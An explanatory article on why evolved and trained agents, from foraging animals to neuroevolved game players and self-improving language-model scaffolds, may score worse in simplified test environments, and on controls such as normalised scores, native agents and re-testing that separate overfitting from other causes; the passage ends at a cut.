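# How evolved agents perform in simplified environments, and when a performance gap shows overfitting

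## Evolved agents, training environments and simplified tests

An evolved agent is a decision-maker whose behaviour comes from repeated variation and selection on a score rather than from a designer. Examples include animals, the simulated creatures in biological models, some robot controllers and game players, and, more recently, some of the software that researchers build around large language models. Selection keeps whatever succeeds in the environment where agents are scored, but a successful agent does not always do as well in an easier version of that environment. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, argue that rules adapted to a complex natural world can make animals look irrational in simplified laboratory tasks. Feher da Silva and Baldo (2012) report a similar effect in simulation in *A Simple Artificial Life Model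 Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making*. When they moved artificial animals from patterned sequences to patternless ones, those that had been able to learn the patterns fell behind those that had not.

An agent may score lower in an easier environment because its decision rules work only in the setting where they evolved. It may also score lower because fewer points are available in the test or the test is harder than it looks. Researchers use normalised scores and control agents to account for these possibilities.

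### The evolutionary loop

The *Introduction* to *Neuroevolution* (2025), a textbook by Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang, David Ha and Risto Miikkulainen, describes a small version of the process. The algorithm starts with 100 random sets of weights for a neural network, the numbers that determine how strongly one artificial neuron affects another. It runs the network on the task once with each set and records how well it does. It keeps the best 20 sets and replaces the other 80 with new ones, made by combining weights from two or more survivors (crossover) and changing some weights at random (mutation). It then scores all 100 again and repeats the cycle until one set does the task well enough.

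Other versions select less harshly. In *Computational evolution of decision-making strategies*, Kvam, Cesario and colleagues (2015) evolved agents whose brains were small networks of logic gates. In each trial, an agent received pairs of binary digits from one of two sources and had to name the source. The first source produced mostly 0s on the left and 1s on the right, and the second did the reverse. A correct answer earned one point; a wrong answer, or no answer after 100 pairs, earned nothing. Each agent went through 100 trials. For each place in the next generation, the program picked a parent at random and copied its genome with random mutations. The chance of being picked was proportional to an agent's points, so an agent with 90 points was twice as likely to be picked as one with 45. Each population held 100 agents and evolved for 10,000 generations.

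Fitness is the score that determines which agents leave copies in the next generation. In nature it is reproductive success, but in an experiment the experimenter chooses what to count. Anything left out has no direct effect on selection. For example, Kvam and colleagues counted correct answers and set no penalty for a large brain.

The environment is everything outside the agent that affects what it perceives, what its actions lead to and how many points it earns. This includes other agents and statistical regularities, such as food tending to lie in clumps. The training environment is the one in which the agents were scored and selected. Seth (2007), in *The ecology of action selection*, stresses that an animal's behaviour reflects interactions among brain, body and environment. A fitness score therefore describes an agent and an environment together.

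The loop does not check why an agent scored well. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, a later chapter of the textbook, explains that evolutionary algorithms use only the total reward at the end of a run. An agent that collects its points with a rule that would work anywhere can therefore expect the same number of offspring as one that collects as many by exploiting a peculiarity of the training environment.

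### Heuristics

Many evolved rules are heuristics, which Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, define as efficient cognitive processes that ignore part of the information. The definition extends easily to artificial agents, for which a heuristic is a decision rule that uses only part of the available information.

In the task with the two sources, whether such a rule is good enough depends on how reliable the digits are. In the easiest version, once the signal had built up to full strength, each digit had a 90% chance of pointing to the true source. Both digits then pointed the right way in 81% of pairs and the wrong way in 1%. The remaining pairs were mixed and carried no information about the source. An agent that answered on the first unmixed pair would be right about 99% of the time. In the hardest version, each digit was right only 60% of the time, so both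 were right in 36% of pairs and both wrong in 16%. The same rule would then be right about 69% of the time, and adding up evidence over many pairs would improve accuracy.

The evolved agents roughly fit this arithmetic. In easy environments, their brains ended up with about 15 to 20 connections, and their answers depended mostly on the last few inputs. In the hardest environments, their brains had close to 35 connections, and their answers depended on a longer history of inputs.

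A heuristic is therefore not a defect in itself. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that a mind that ignores information can handle uncertainty more efficiently and robustly than one that uses resource-intensive, general-purpose strategies. But what an agent can safely ignore depends on the environment, so a rule that works well in one environment may ignore information that matters in another.

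### What evolves

The loop works on anything that a program can vary, run and score. In neuroevolution, the evolution of neural networks, the program usually varies the weights, but it can also vary the wiring. NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) starts with networks whose inputs connect straight to their outputs, and mutations then add neurons and connections. Feher da Silva and Baldo let the genes set both the weights and the parameters by which an artificial animal learned during its life, so their agents both evolved and learned.

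Behavioural ecologists often study rules with far fewer evolving parts. In *Evolution of a flexible rule for foraging that copes with environmental variation*, Higginson, Fawcett and Houston (2015) consider an animal that must decide whether to forage. They start from the observation that selection balances the benefits of a complex strategy against its costs. The evolving part of such a rule can be a single number, such as the level of energy reserves below which the animal goes out to feed.

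Program code can also evolve. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) uses a language model to search for better learning programs for simulated walking machines.

In agents built on language models, the part that evolves is often the software around the model. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) writes an agent of generation t as Aₜ = (θ, Σₜ), where θ is the language model's parameters and Σₜ is the scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control logic that let the model carry out a task. The parameters stay fixed, and only the scaffold changes between generations. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) also includes systems in which the model evolves.

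In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a loop of this kind that differs from the textbook version in two ways. First, the parent agent, which writes software, designs its mutations instead of changing at random. It analyses the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and programs it into its own code. Second, new versions join an archive instead of replacing old ones, provided they run and can still edit code. Any version in the archive can become a parent later, and is more likely to if it has a high score and few offspring so far. Fitness is the score on a benchmark, a fixed collection of programming problems. The benchmark is the agent's training environment, so one can ask, as with a foraging animal, how much of its success would carry over to other environments.

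### Ways to simplify an environment

A simplified environment is a test environment made by removing or holding constant some features of the training environment, or of the task it represents. For example, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, built HackAtari, a suite of altered Atari video games, by overwriting cells of each game's memory while the game runs.

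One way to simplify an environment is to remove the other agents, for example by hiding the opponent in the table-tennis game Pong or, in a model of foraging, by putting an animal that evolved in a crowd alone in a field. Another is to remove dangers. In Kangaroo, the player leads a mother kangaroo to her joey while monkeys punch her and throw coconuts, and a HackAtari version removes both the monkeys and the coconuts. A third is to freeze what moves. In Freeway, the player has to get a chicken across a busy road, which becomes trivial when the cars stand still. A modified Frostbite lines up the drifting ice blocks and stops them, and a version of Pong keeps the opponent still while the ball flies towards the agent.

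Removing a statistical regularity makes no difference that an observer would notice at a glance. Feher da Silva and Baldo shuffled the sequences that their artificial animals had to predict, which destroyed the repeating pattern but kept the proportions of 0s and 1s the same. Fawcett and colleagues point out that some standard laboratory procedures similarly eliminate the correlation between past and future conditions that real animals would meet in nature.

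The last method is to reduce the scale. In *COvolve* (2026), a language model generates both the agents' decision programs and the grid worlds that challenge them. These worlds grow into mazes with several keys and doors that the agent must handle in order, while the test worlds have at most one key and one locked door. The evolved programs did well in the test worlds, so agents don't always perform worse in simpler environments.

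Removing features from a task does not always make it easier, so experimenters need an independent way to judge difficulty. Blüml and colleagues count a change as a simplification if human players' scores stay the same or improve after it. Most of the changes they tested on people met this standard, but a new maze in Ms. Pac-Man did not, because human scores fell there too. The standard makes sense for games that people can play, but there are no human players to compare with a simulated forager or a box-packing program. In those cases, the experimenter has to calculate the best achievable score or evolve a second population in the test environment.

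### Overfitting to instances and overfitting to a setting

A learner driver practises keeping to the speed limit on one route until she knows by heart where the limit changes. On another route in the same city, she gets it wrong. This is overfitting to instances, because her success depended on the particular cases she had practised on and disappears on new cases of the same kind.

A second learner practises all over the city and sets his speed by the cars around him, without reading the signs. He does well on every street, even ones he has never seen, because there is always traffic and most of it keeps to the limit. Early one Sunday he drives down an empty road. Driving is easier there, but he does not know how fast to go. This is overfitting to a setting, because his success depended on a feature of the training environment, other cars, that the task of obeying the limit does not guarantee.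 The speed of the traffic was a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but is not part of what makes it right.

More practice of the same kind fixes the first driver's problem but not the second's, and the same is true of evolved agents. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution* describes a simulated two-legged walker that has to cross randomly generated terrain. If each candidate gets a single run, a weak one may get easy terrain by luck and pass into the next generation. When candidates were scored on their average over 16 runs, the final walker exceeded the 300 points that count as solving the task. Without averaging, the best reached about 220 to 230. Averaging helps because the 16 terrains differ, but it could not reveal that a walker relied on something common to all of them.

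*Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) similarly distinguishes data overfitting from environment overfitting. Environment overfitting is somewhat narrower than overfitting to a setting, since it refers to a learning algorithm that a human designer has tuned too closely to one environment. More importantly here, the paper also distinguishes fitting from overfitting. An algorithm fits if it suits the range of environments its designer intended, at the expense of all others, and overfits if it suits the evaluation at the expense of that range. If the second driver will never leave rush-hour traffic, his habit is a good fit and the empty road is an unfair test. Scores alone therefore can't determine whether a failure in a simplified environment counts as overfitting, because that depends on what the agent was for.

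### Directions of test, and agents trained by reinforcement learning

Researchers can move an agent from a rich environment to a simple one or from a simple one to a rich one. Moves from simple to rich are common in robotics, and their results vary. In *RLDISCOVER*, a program that evolved on the simplest walking task in the suite improved results on seven of eight other tasks and made the eighth worse. When an agent fails after such a move, the failure is hard to interpret because the richer task may require skills the agent never needed in training. Blüml and colleagues chose simplifications because added difficulty cannot explain a drop in performance on an easier task. What follows mainly covers the move from rich to simple, with the opposite move as a comparison.

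Some of the best evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a single agent acts in an environment, receives rewards and adjusts its own parameters to collect more reward. These agents did not evolve, but evolution and reinforcement learning often tackle the same tasks in the same simulators, and both can strengthen rules that rely on incidental cues. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. A rule that relies on the paddle earns reward, so evolution will copy the agent that uses it, and reinforcement learning will adjust the agent to rely on it more. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the general symptom in an agent that trained in one fixed environment and kept improving there while its scores in unseen environments stayed low.

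Reinforcement learning mostly improves one solution step by step, whereas evolution compares many solutions by their total scores, and this difference could affect how their agents perform in altered games. Nisioti, Pedersen and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?*, found that methods for evolving neural networks vary in how well they carry skills from task to task, and that they frequently do better than reinforcement learning. An evolved agent therefore may not fail as badly as one trained by reinforcement learning in the same altered game. But the tasks in their comparison grew more complex from one to the next, and the advantage might not hold when tasks become simpler.

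## How to measure the gap and what it can mean

Suppose an evolved agent scores 80 points in its training environment and 60 in a simplified one. The raw gap is the training score minus the test score, here 20 points. Reinforcement-learning researchers call the same quantity the generalisation gap, which *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) writes as

GenGap(π) = R(π, training) − R(π, test)

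where π is the agent's policy, the rule that turns what it perceives into what it does, and R is its expected total reward. The survey warns that the size of the gap may mean little if rewards in the two environments are not comparable. In simplified environments they often aren't. Removing a feature can change how many points there are to win, and also how many an agent collects by acting at random.

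### Floors and ceilings

Say that in training, random behaviour scores 20 and the best achievable behaviour scores 100. In the simplified test, random behaviour scores 40 and the best achievable is 80. The normalised score places the agent between these two anchors:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (best − random)

In training this gives (80 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 0.75, and in the test (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.50. The agent did get worse relative to what was possible, but its poorer play accounts for only half of the 20-point drop. If it had kept its 0.75, it would have scored 70 in the test, so the other ten points come from the change of scale.

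The raw gap can even have the wrong sign. In Blüml and colleagues' tests of the Atari game Asterix, random play scored 219 points in the original and 2,063 in an altered version called obelix, while the human average rose from 1,358 to 20,384. An agent trained with i-DQN, a reinforcement-learning method, scored 4,017 in the original and 6,269 in obelix, so its raw score rose by more than half. But on a scale where random play is 0 and the human average is 1, its score fell from 3.3 to 0.23.

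Blüml and colleagues' own measure, performance change, corrects for the floor but not for the ceiling:

performance change = [(test − random in test) − (training − random in training)] / |training − random in training|

It comes to about +11% for the i-DQN agent in Asterix, because the ceiling rose. It comes to (20 − 60) / 60, or −67%, for the invented agent, whose ceiling fell, although the normalised score fell by only a third.

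Both anchors have to come from the environment the agent is playing in. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) uses human scores from the original game to normalise results on both the original and altered games, but acknowledges that testing people on the altered games would be the correct way. In the invented example, keeping the training ceiling of 100 would turn the test score of 0.50 into 0.33. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recomputes both anchors for every test condition, but its upper anchor is an agent trained only under the default condition. That works for ranking other methods against the default agent, but it can't show how well the default agent copes with each condition, because that agent scores 1 everywhere by definition.

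Normalising also helps when a study combines results from several environments. Whiteson and colleagues point out that the unit of reward is arbitrary. In Mountain Car, a standard benchmark, the agent loses 1 point per time step, but it could just as well lose 1,000, and that change can reverse the ranking of two agents by their average score across environments. They compare averaging such scores to averaging a Celsius reading with a Fahrenheit one. They propose instead estimating the probability that one agent outscores another in a random trial in the same environment, by counting wins over matched trials. This method needs no common scale, so it is useful when nobody knows the best achievable score.

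### Native agents and the two-by-two design

Another way round an unknown ceiling is to evolve a second agent in the test environment itself. Suppose this native agent scores 78 there. Then

transfer cost = native agent's score − newcomer's score = 78 − 60 = 18

Both agents face the same environment, so a low maximum score cannot explain the difference. Transfer gaps can be compared across environments by dividing each one by the score range between random and best play, which here gives 18 / 40 = 0.45.

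Biologists have made such comparisons for about a century by moving plants and animals between sites. Kawecki and Ebert (2004), in *Conceptual issues in local adaptation*, describe two criteria for deciding whether populations have adapted to their own sites. "Home vs. away", like the raw gap, compares a population's fitness at its own site with its fitness elsewhere. "Local vs. foreign", like the transfer cost, compares residents with newcomers at one site. They treat the second as the test of local adaptation, because natural selection acts on differences between genotypes in the same habitat. A plant perfectly adapted to poor soil may still produce more seed in rich soil, although other plants would outcompete it there.

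The transfer cost also has a weakness, because the native agent might simply be better at everything. To check this, researchers need the full two-by-two design, in which they evolve agents in environment A and in environment B and test both kinds in both environments. The numbers below continue the example, with an invented score of 65 for the native agent in the training environment.

| | Tested in A (training) | Tested in B (simplified) |
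|---|---|---|
| Evolved in A | 80 | 60 |
| Evolved in B | 65 | 78 |

Blanquart, Kaltz and colleagues (2013), in *A practical guide to measuring local adaptation*, show what each comparison picks up. They split fitness into three parts: the quality of the genotype (g), the quality of the habitat (h) and the fit between the two (a). Applied to agents, with W(A,B) as the score of an agent evolved in A and tested in B, this gives

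raw gap = W(A,A) − W(A,B) = (h_A − h_B) + (a_AA − a_AB)

transfer cost = W(B,B) − W(A,B) = (g_B − g_A) + (a_BB − a_AB)

full contrast = ½[W(A,A) + W(B,B) − W(A,B) − W(B,A)] = ½[a_AA + a_BB − a_AB − a_BA]

The raw gap mixes fit with how easy each environment is, and the transfer cost mixes fit with how good each agent is in general. The full contrast cancels both effects and here equals ½(80 + 78 − 60 − 65) = 16.5 points. If the native agent had scored 95 in A instead of 65, the raw gap and the transfer cost would not change, but the contrast would shrink to 1.5. The agent from A would then look like the product of a poor evolutionary run, since the native agent would outscore it even in A.

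The cancellation works only if h is a fixed bonus that every agent receives. When the environments also differ in range, as these do, normalising should come first. After normalising, the four cells are 0.75, 0.50, 0.56 and 0.95, and the contrast is 0.32.

Kawecki and Ebert also call for several independently evolved populations from each type of habitat. With only one per habitat, a difference due to selection looks the same as one due to chance events in the populations' histories. For artificial agents, this means several separate evolutionary runs per environment, because testing one champion a thousand times only measures that champion more precisely. This requirement is easy to miss in computer experiments.

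The design extends to any number of environments. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) gives a matrix for language-model agents, with a row for each training environment and a column for each test environment. Such tables are fairly new for self-improving agents. *AutoEnv* (2025) notes that these agents typically show improvement within a single domain and that learning across environments "has remained largely unmeasured".

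### Fresh cases and fresh trials

The two-by-two table cannot separate overfitting to instances from overfitting to a setting, because an agent that has memorised its training cases will also fail in B. A third test, on new cases drawn from A, can separate them. If the agent that scored 80 gets only 62 on the new cases, most of the raw gap appears without any change of setting. If it gets 79, memorised cases explain almost none of the gap. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) similarly separates tests of language-model agents on unseen tasks in a familiar environment from tests in an unfamiliar one.

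*Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning* (Ha and Jeong, 2023) provides a clear case of overfitting to instances, although its agents were trained by reinforcement learning rather than evolved. Groups of 100 agents searched for high-payoff strings of 15 binary digits. A "landscape" assigned each string a payoff of up to 100. At each step, an agent saw its own string and payoff and those of three neighbours, produced a new string, and kept it if it had a higher payoff.

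When Ha and Jeong trained agents on a single landscape, the agents learned to output the best string whatever their neighbours were doing, and scored 100. Agents trained on ten fixed landscapes scored over 80 on those ten but failed on new random ones. Agents learned to copy successful neighbours only when every round of training used a new landscape, and this rule also worked on landscapes they had not seen before.

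The training score also needs to be measured again. An evolutionary run usually ends with the agent that scored highest, and the highest of many noisy scores is probably a lucky one. For example, 16 agents might all have a long-run average of 70 points and each be tested once, with a random error of 5 points (one standard deviation). The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score about 79. If it is retested in a simplified environment that is exactly as hard, it will score about 70, a gap of 9 points that the change of environment did not cause.

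Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the general formula for independent errors:

expected overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the spread of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between candidates (unrelated to the h for habitat quality above), and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates. If the 16 agents' true scores also varied, with a spread as large as the noise, the winner's measured score would still be about 6 points too high.

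Hu and Tang then measured the effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite whenever it scored better on a small set of questions. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 unseen questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. These figures include some overfitting to instances as well as luck, because every generation was scored on the same questions. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points, so a gap of 5 points measured that way would mean little.

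The bias appears even when few candidates compete. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes evolving an agent's scaffold with two candidates per round. Three accepted versions scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when they won, but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when measured again. Luck can also decide which run looks best. In *Feedback Over Form* (2026), which evolved arrangements of small language models for writing code, the strongest champion on re-testing did not come from the run with the highest fitness during the search. Re-testing several finalists is therefore worthwhile, as is measuring the chosen one again afterward, because choosing among them is another round of selection.

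Some algorithms already retest their champions during the search. The one in *Behavior-based Neuroevolutionary Training in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) evaluates the current champion repeatedly and uses its mean score as its fitness. This makes selection steadier, but the mean still includes the lucky score that made the agent champion, so a report of the gap should exclude that score. However, *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) shows that simple algorithms can do much better without re-evaluating parents, because an unlucky second score can make a good parent lose to a worse offspring. This is a reason to be careful about retesting during evolution, but it doesn't affect how to measure the final champion.

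### From a gap to overfitting

A performance drop in a simplified environment is evidence of overfitting to a setting only if several assumptions hold. Each assumption rules out another possible cause of the same drop.

| Premise | Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The agent really was that good in training. | Noise: the champion was lucky. | New trials in A, on fresh cases |
| The test left room to do as well. | A lower ceiling | Best achievable score in B, or a native agent |
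| The agent could make sense of what it perceived. | Unfamiliar inputs | A change that looks as large but leaves the suspected cue in place |
| Success meant the same thing in both places. | A changed goal | One outcome, scored the same way in A and B |
| The intended task includes the test environment. | Sound adaptation to A | A statement, made before the test, of what the agent is for |

Unfamiliar inputs are the hardest of these to exclude, because removing a feature nearly always changes what the agent perceives. If a Pong agent fails when its opponent disappears from the screen, it may have used the opponent's paddle to locate the ball, or its network may respond erratically to any picture unlike those in training. Recolouring the paddle, or hiding something irrelevant of the same size, would help distinguish these explanations. If the agent still plays well after those changes and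 fails only without the paddle, it probably relied on the paddle. Another check is to keep the paddle visible but make it move independently of the ball. Testing human players can help show whether a change made the game harder, but it doesn't rule out unfamiliar inputs, since a change that people hardly notice may be a large one for a network.

Biologists face a version of this problem when moving an organism harms it. Kawecki and Ebert recommend keeping all samples under common conditions for two or three generations before measuring fitness. For artificial agents that learn during their lives, a rough equivalent is to give the newcomer as much practice in the test environment as the native agent gets.

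Simplifying a game can change the agent's goal even when the scoring rules stay the same. In Kangaroo, the player earns points for punching monkeys as well as for reaching the joey. A version without monkeys removes those points, so an agent that scored mostly by punching may score almost nothing even if it navigates exactly as before. Counting how often it reaches the joey in each version would show whether it ever had that skill. A native agent's score can't separate the effect of the new goal from the effect of the new environment, because a native agent learns both as it evolves.

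*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses another baseline, the agent's own score before training. After language-model agents trained in BabyAI, their score in WebShop, another of the study's test environments, fell from 28.59 to 10.25. Training had therefore weakened an ability the agents already had. The paper's explanation is that BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and the agents came to depend on the list. That would be overfitting to a setting if the agents were meant to work without such a list. If the explanation is right, training in a version of BabyAI without the list should prevent most of the loss.

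### When there is no gap

The absence of a gap is weak evidence that a rule is general. An agent that acts at random has a normalised score of 0 in both environments, so it has no normalised gap. In *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023), several methods of generating training levels produced agents with small gaps because the agents did poorly on both the training and test levels. The 2021 survey recommends judging agents by their test performance first and using the gap as an additional measure.

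An agent's normalised score may also fall when the raw gap is zero. With the anchors from the example, an agent that scores 50 in both environments has a normalised score that falls from 0.375 to 0.25.

A good agent with equal normalised scores may still rely on a narrow rule if its shortcut still works in the test. For example, a learner driver who matches the speed of the surrounding traffic would pass on any busy street. The test may also be so easy that any sensible rule succeeds, as in the easiest version of Kvam and colleagues' two-source task. A test can detect reliance on a particular shortcut only if using that shortcut would lower the score.

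### Adaptation or overfitting?

Once the controls have ruled out noise, ceilings, strange inputs and changed goals, the gap may still reflect sound adaptation. Whiteson and colleagues' work on environment overfitting is directly relevant, although it concerns designers of learning algorithms. A designer who knows Mountain Car well could submit a program that plays the optimal policy from the first step, and it would beat every program that actually learns. We therefore cannot tell from a score on one known environment whether it reflects learning or the designer's prior knowledge.

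One proposed method tests agents on a generalized environment, G = ⟨Θ, μ⟩, where Θ is a set of environments and μ gives the probability of drawing each one. For example, a simulated helicopter might have to hover in wind whose speed changes from trial to trial. In the open version of the method, designers may practise on as many draws from G as they like. In the secret version, they get a fixed sample, and a third party holds the rest.

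To test the idea, they compared three versions of tile coding, a technique that divides the range of each observation into cells. One version had to find the range as it ran, one used a fixed range wide enough for every environment, and a "cheater" received the exact range each time. They tried 3,024 settings of each version on 25 environments and ran the best settings on 100 new ones. The adaptive version beat the fixed one in all three families of environments and roughly matched the cheater. Its advantage would not have appeared on a single environment, because a designer can look up the range beforehand. *Building2Building* (2026) raises a similar concern, that repeated evaluation on the same reinforcement-learning benchmarks may lead to overfitting to them.

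The useful part of this scheme for a simplified test is μ, because it sets in advance which environments count and how much. Nobody specifies a μ for an animal, and the nearest substitute is the range of conditions in which its ancestors lived, which biologists have to reconstruct.

In Ha and Jeong's cross-test, whether an agent seems overfitted depends on which environments count. They trained one agent in a landscape that changed every 50 steps and another in a smoother landscape that stayed the same for 400 steps. They then tested both, along with two agents trained under other conditions, in each environment. Each agent did best in the environment it was trained in and poorly in the opposite one, so the agent trained in the changing landscape failed in one that was smoother, steadier and allowed more time.

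When a neighbour had a better string, the agent from the changing environment copied it more faithfully, reproducing each digit with an average probability of 0.9941, compared with 0.9269 for the other agent. If those averages held for all 15 digits independently, the first agent would copy the whole string correctly about 92% of the time and the second about 32%. Ha and Jeong read the difference as "a proper adaptation to the environment". A plausible reason is that faithful copying spreads a good string quickly, which matters when the string will be worthless in 50 steps, while imperfect copying turns up new strings, which helps when there is time to use them.

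The scores alone do not establish that reading, since two agents that had each overfitted to its own setting would produce the same pattern. But other facts support it. The agents trained on constantly changing random landscapes, so they could not have memorised the cases. If speed is part of what makes an action right in a changing world, a high rate of copying is also not a shortcut like watching the opponent's paddle. And Ha and Jeong set out to find the best strategy for a given environment, so they were not aiming for agents that also did well in the opposite one. Someone who wanted one agent for both environments could call both agents overfitted based on the same scores.

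The comparison used only one trained model per environment, so by Kawecki and Ebert's standard, chance differences between training runs can't be ruled out, however many times the models were tested. It also lacked an agent trained on a mixture of the two environments. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* includes such a test, comparing mixed training with training in each environment alone. If a mixed agent matched each specialist in the specialist's own training environment, the specialists' weaker performance in the other environment would have brought no benefit. If it fell short of both in repeated runs, that would suggest a trade-off, in which an agent of this kind can do better in one environment only by doing worse in the other.

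## Why rules adapted to a varied world can fail in a simple test: models and animal experiments

In most laboratory tasks, an animal chooses between a few options that each give rewards at a fixed rate, and the result of one trial has no bearing on the next. In nature, conditions vary from place to place and from day to day. They also tend to last, so a patch of ground that has food now will probably have some in an hour. Fawcett and colleagues call this variation heterogeneity and this persistence autocorrelation, and argue that selection favours rules that exploit both. Animals still use those rules in the laboratory, where the experimenter has removed the patterns that made them work.

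### A patch that stays good

Suppose a patch is either good or bad, with equal odds. A visit to a good patch yields food with probability 0.8, and a visit to a bad one with probability 0.2. From one visit to the next, the patch keeps its state with probability 0.9. For a forager that has just found food, the chance of finding more follows in three steps:

P(patch was good, given food) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

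P(patch is good next time) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

P(food next time) = 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644

If a second site nearby has food with probability 0.55 on every visit, the forager should stay after finding food. After an empty visit, the same calculation gives 0.356, so it should leave. The forager can make the same choices without the arithmetic by following the rule "stay after food, leave after none."

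Now an experimenter sets the state of the patch at random before every visit. The patch still has food half the time, but food on one visit no longer predicts food on the next. The chance of food after a reward is 0.5, so the forager loses 0.05 on average each time it stays.

Suppose each round consists of one visit to the patch and then one choice. With the persistent patch, a forager using the rule earns 0.644 in half the rounds and 0.55 in the other half, an average of 0.597. With the redrawn patch it earns 0.525, so the raw gap is 0.072. But no rule could earn more than 0.55 with the redrawn patch, which a native forager would get by always going to the other site. The loss from transfer is therefore only 0.025. The remaining 0.047, about two thirds of the gap, comes from a lower ceiling, because the experimenter removed useful information.

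### State-dependent valuation

When starlings learn about one food source while hungry and another while well fed, they later prefer the one from the hungry period, even if it makes them wait longer for food. Fish and locusts show similar preferences. Fawcett and colleagues explain this by the link between hunger and food supply in nature. Where conditions persist, an animal with low reserves is probably still in a poor spell. If one food is best in rich times and another in poor times, and the animal can't perceive which it is in, it may benefit from giving extra weight to food it finds while hungry, because a wrong choice matters most in poor times, when it can be fatal. In the laboratory, the experimenter decides when each bird goes hungry, so hunger doesn't predict future conditions, and the bird may pick the slower source.

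McNamara, Trimmer and Houston put this reasoning into a simulation. Halpern and Seeman (2016) describe and rerun it in *Is state-dependent valuation more adaptive than simpler rules?* An animal must survive a winter of 500 steps with energy reserves of at most 10 units. It burns one unit per step and dies at zero. Conditions are either good or sparse and switch with probability 0.02 per step, so a spell lasts 50 steps on average. A risky food brings an average of 1.8 units in good conditions and 0.8 in sparse ones, while a safe food brings 1.4 and 1.2. Only the risky food in sparse conditions provides less than the animal burns. Half the time the animal can choose between the two foods, and otherwise it must take whichever is available.

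The rule that McNamara's team studied keeps a value V for each food and picks the food with the higher value. After eating, the animal updates that food's value:

V(new) = (1 − β) × V(old) + β × w, where w = u × e^(k(r − 5))

Here u is the energy received, r is the current level of reserves, and β is the speed of learning, set at 0.02. The number k determines how hunger affects the value of food, and when k is zero, hunger has no effect. The best value of k was −0.2. One unit of food then counts as 1.82 when reserves are at 2 and as 0.45 when they are at 9, the same bias the starlings show.

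Halpern and Seeman then tried simpler rules in the same world. An animal that took the safe food whenever it could survived almost 91% of winters, about as many as an imaginary animal that always knew the conditions. Another rule switched to the risky food after that food had yielded two units, and back to the safe food after the risky food had yielded nothing. Animals using this rule survived more than 85% of winters, compared with just under 80% for those using the rule based on hunger. The hunger rule did worse because it adjusted slowly, so animals kept choosing the risky food for some time after a long good spell had ended.

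This is a serious problem for the explanation. Fawcett and colleagues, who include McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, dismiss another group's model of irrational choice because its set of rules left out the optimal one. They reason that you can't argue a rule would have evolved unless it is the best over a sufficiently long timescale. Halpern and Seeman's result means the same objection applies to the hunger model. One advantage of the hunger rule is that an animal can use it without knowing in advance which food is safe, but Halpern and Seeman suggest that an animal could learn this from its last 10 to 15 payoffs.

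Hunger may still be a useful cue. *Trust your gut* models foragers that face both starvation and predators as food availability fluctuates, and finds that relying on bodily state as information works almost as well as optimal Bayesian learning. It is less clear that overvaluing food eaten when hungry is the best way to use the cue.

### Contrast effects

In laboratory experiments in the 1940s, rats ran along a passage to get food. Rats used to large amounts ran more slowly for a small amount than rats that had always received the small amount. Similarly, honeybees that have learned to expect a 50% sugar solution are more likely to abandon a feeder that drops to 20% than bees that have only known 20%. Standard theory does not predict this, because the best response to a reward should not depend on what came before it.

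John McNamara, Tim Fawcett and Alasdair Houston modelled an animal that does not know how its environment changes. In their model, according to the University of Bristol's *Why animals compare the present with the past*, an animal used to rich conditions treats a downturn as temporary and rests until it passes, while an animal used to poor conditions cannot risk doing so.

Suppose, for example, that bad spells end with a daily probability of 0.5 in one kind of world and 0.1 in another. An animal might be 90% sure that it lives in the first kind after a long period of plenty, and 90% sure that it lives in the second after a long period of scarcity. If food is short today, the animal used to plenty should put the chance of recovery tomorrow at 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46, and the one used to scarcity should put it at only 0.14. Waiting is therefore a much better bet for the animal used to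 plenty, even though both face the same shortage.

In the rat experiments, the reward dropped and stayed low. Earlier large rewards no longer predicted a recovery, so a rat that slowed down was saving its energy for an increase that did not happen.

The rats might have slowed down simply because the reward had changed, not because it was smaller. *Positive and negative incentive contrasts lead to relative value perception in ants* discusses generalisation decrement, in which a trained response weakens as the test becomes less like the training. This is the animal version of the problem of unfamiliar inputs. The opposite effect is better evidence for the model, which predicts that animals should work harder after conditions improve than animals that have always had rich conditions. Unfamiliarity alone should not produce that. Researchers have reported this effect in a range of animals, but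 it has often been hard to find, partly because animals on a large reward may already be working about as hard as they can, and partly because some are reluctant to eat unfamiliar food, even if it is better.

### Intransitive choice

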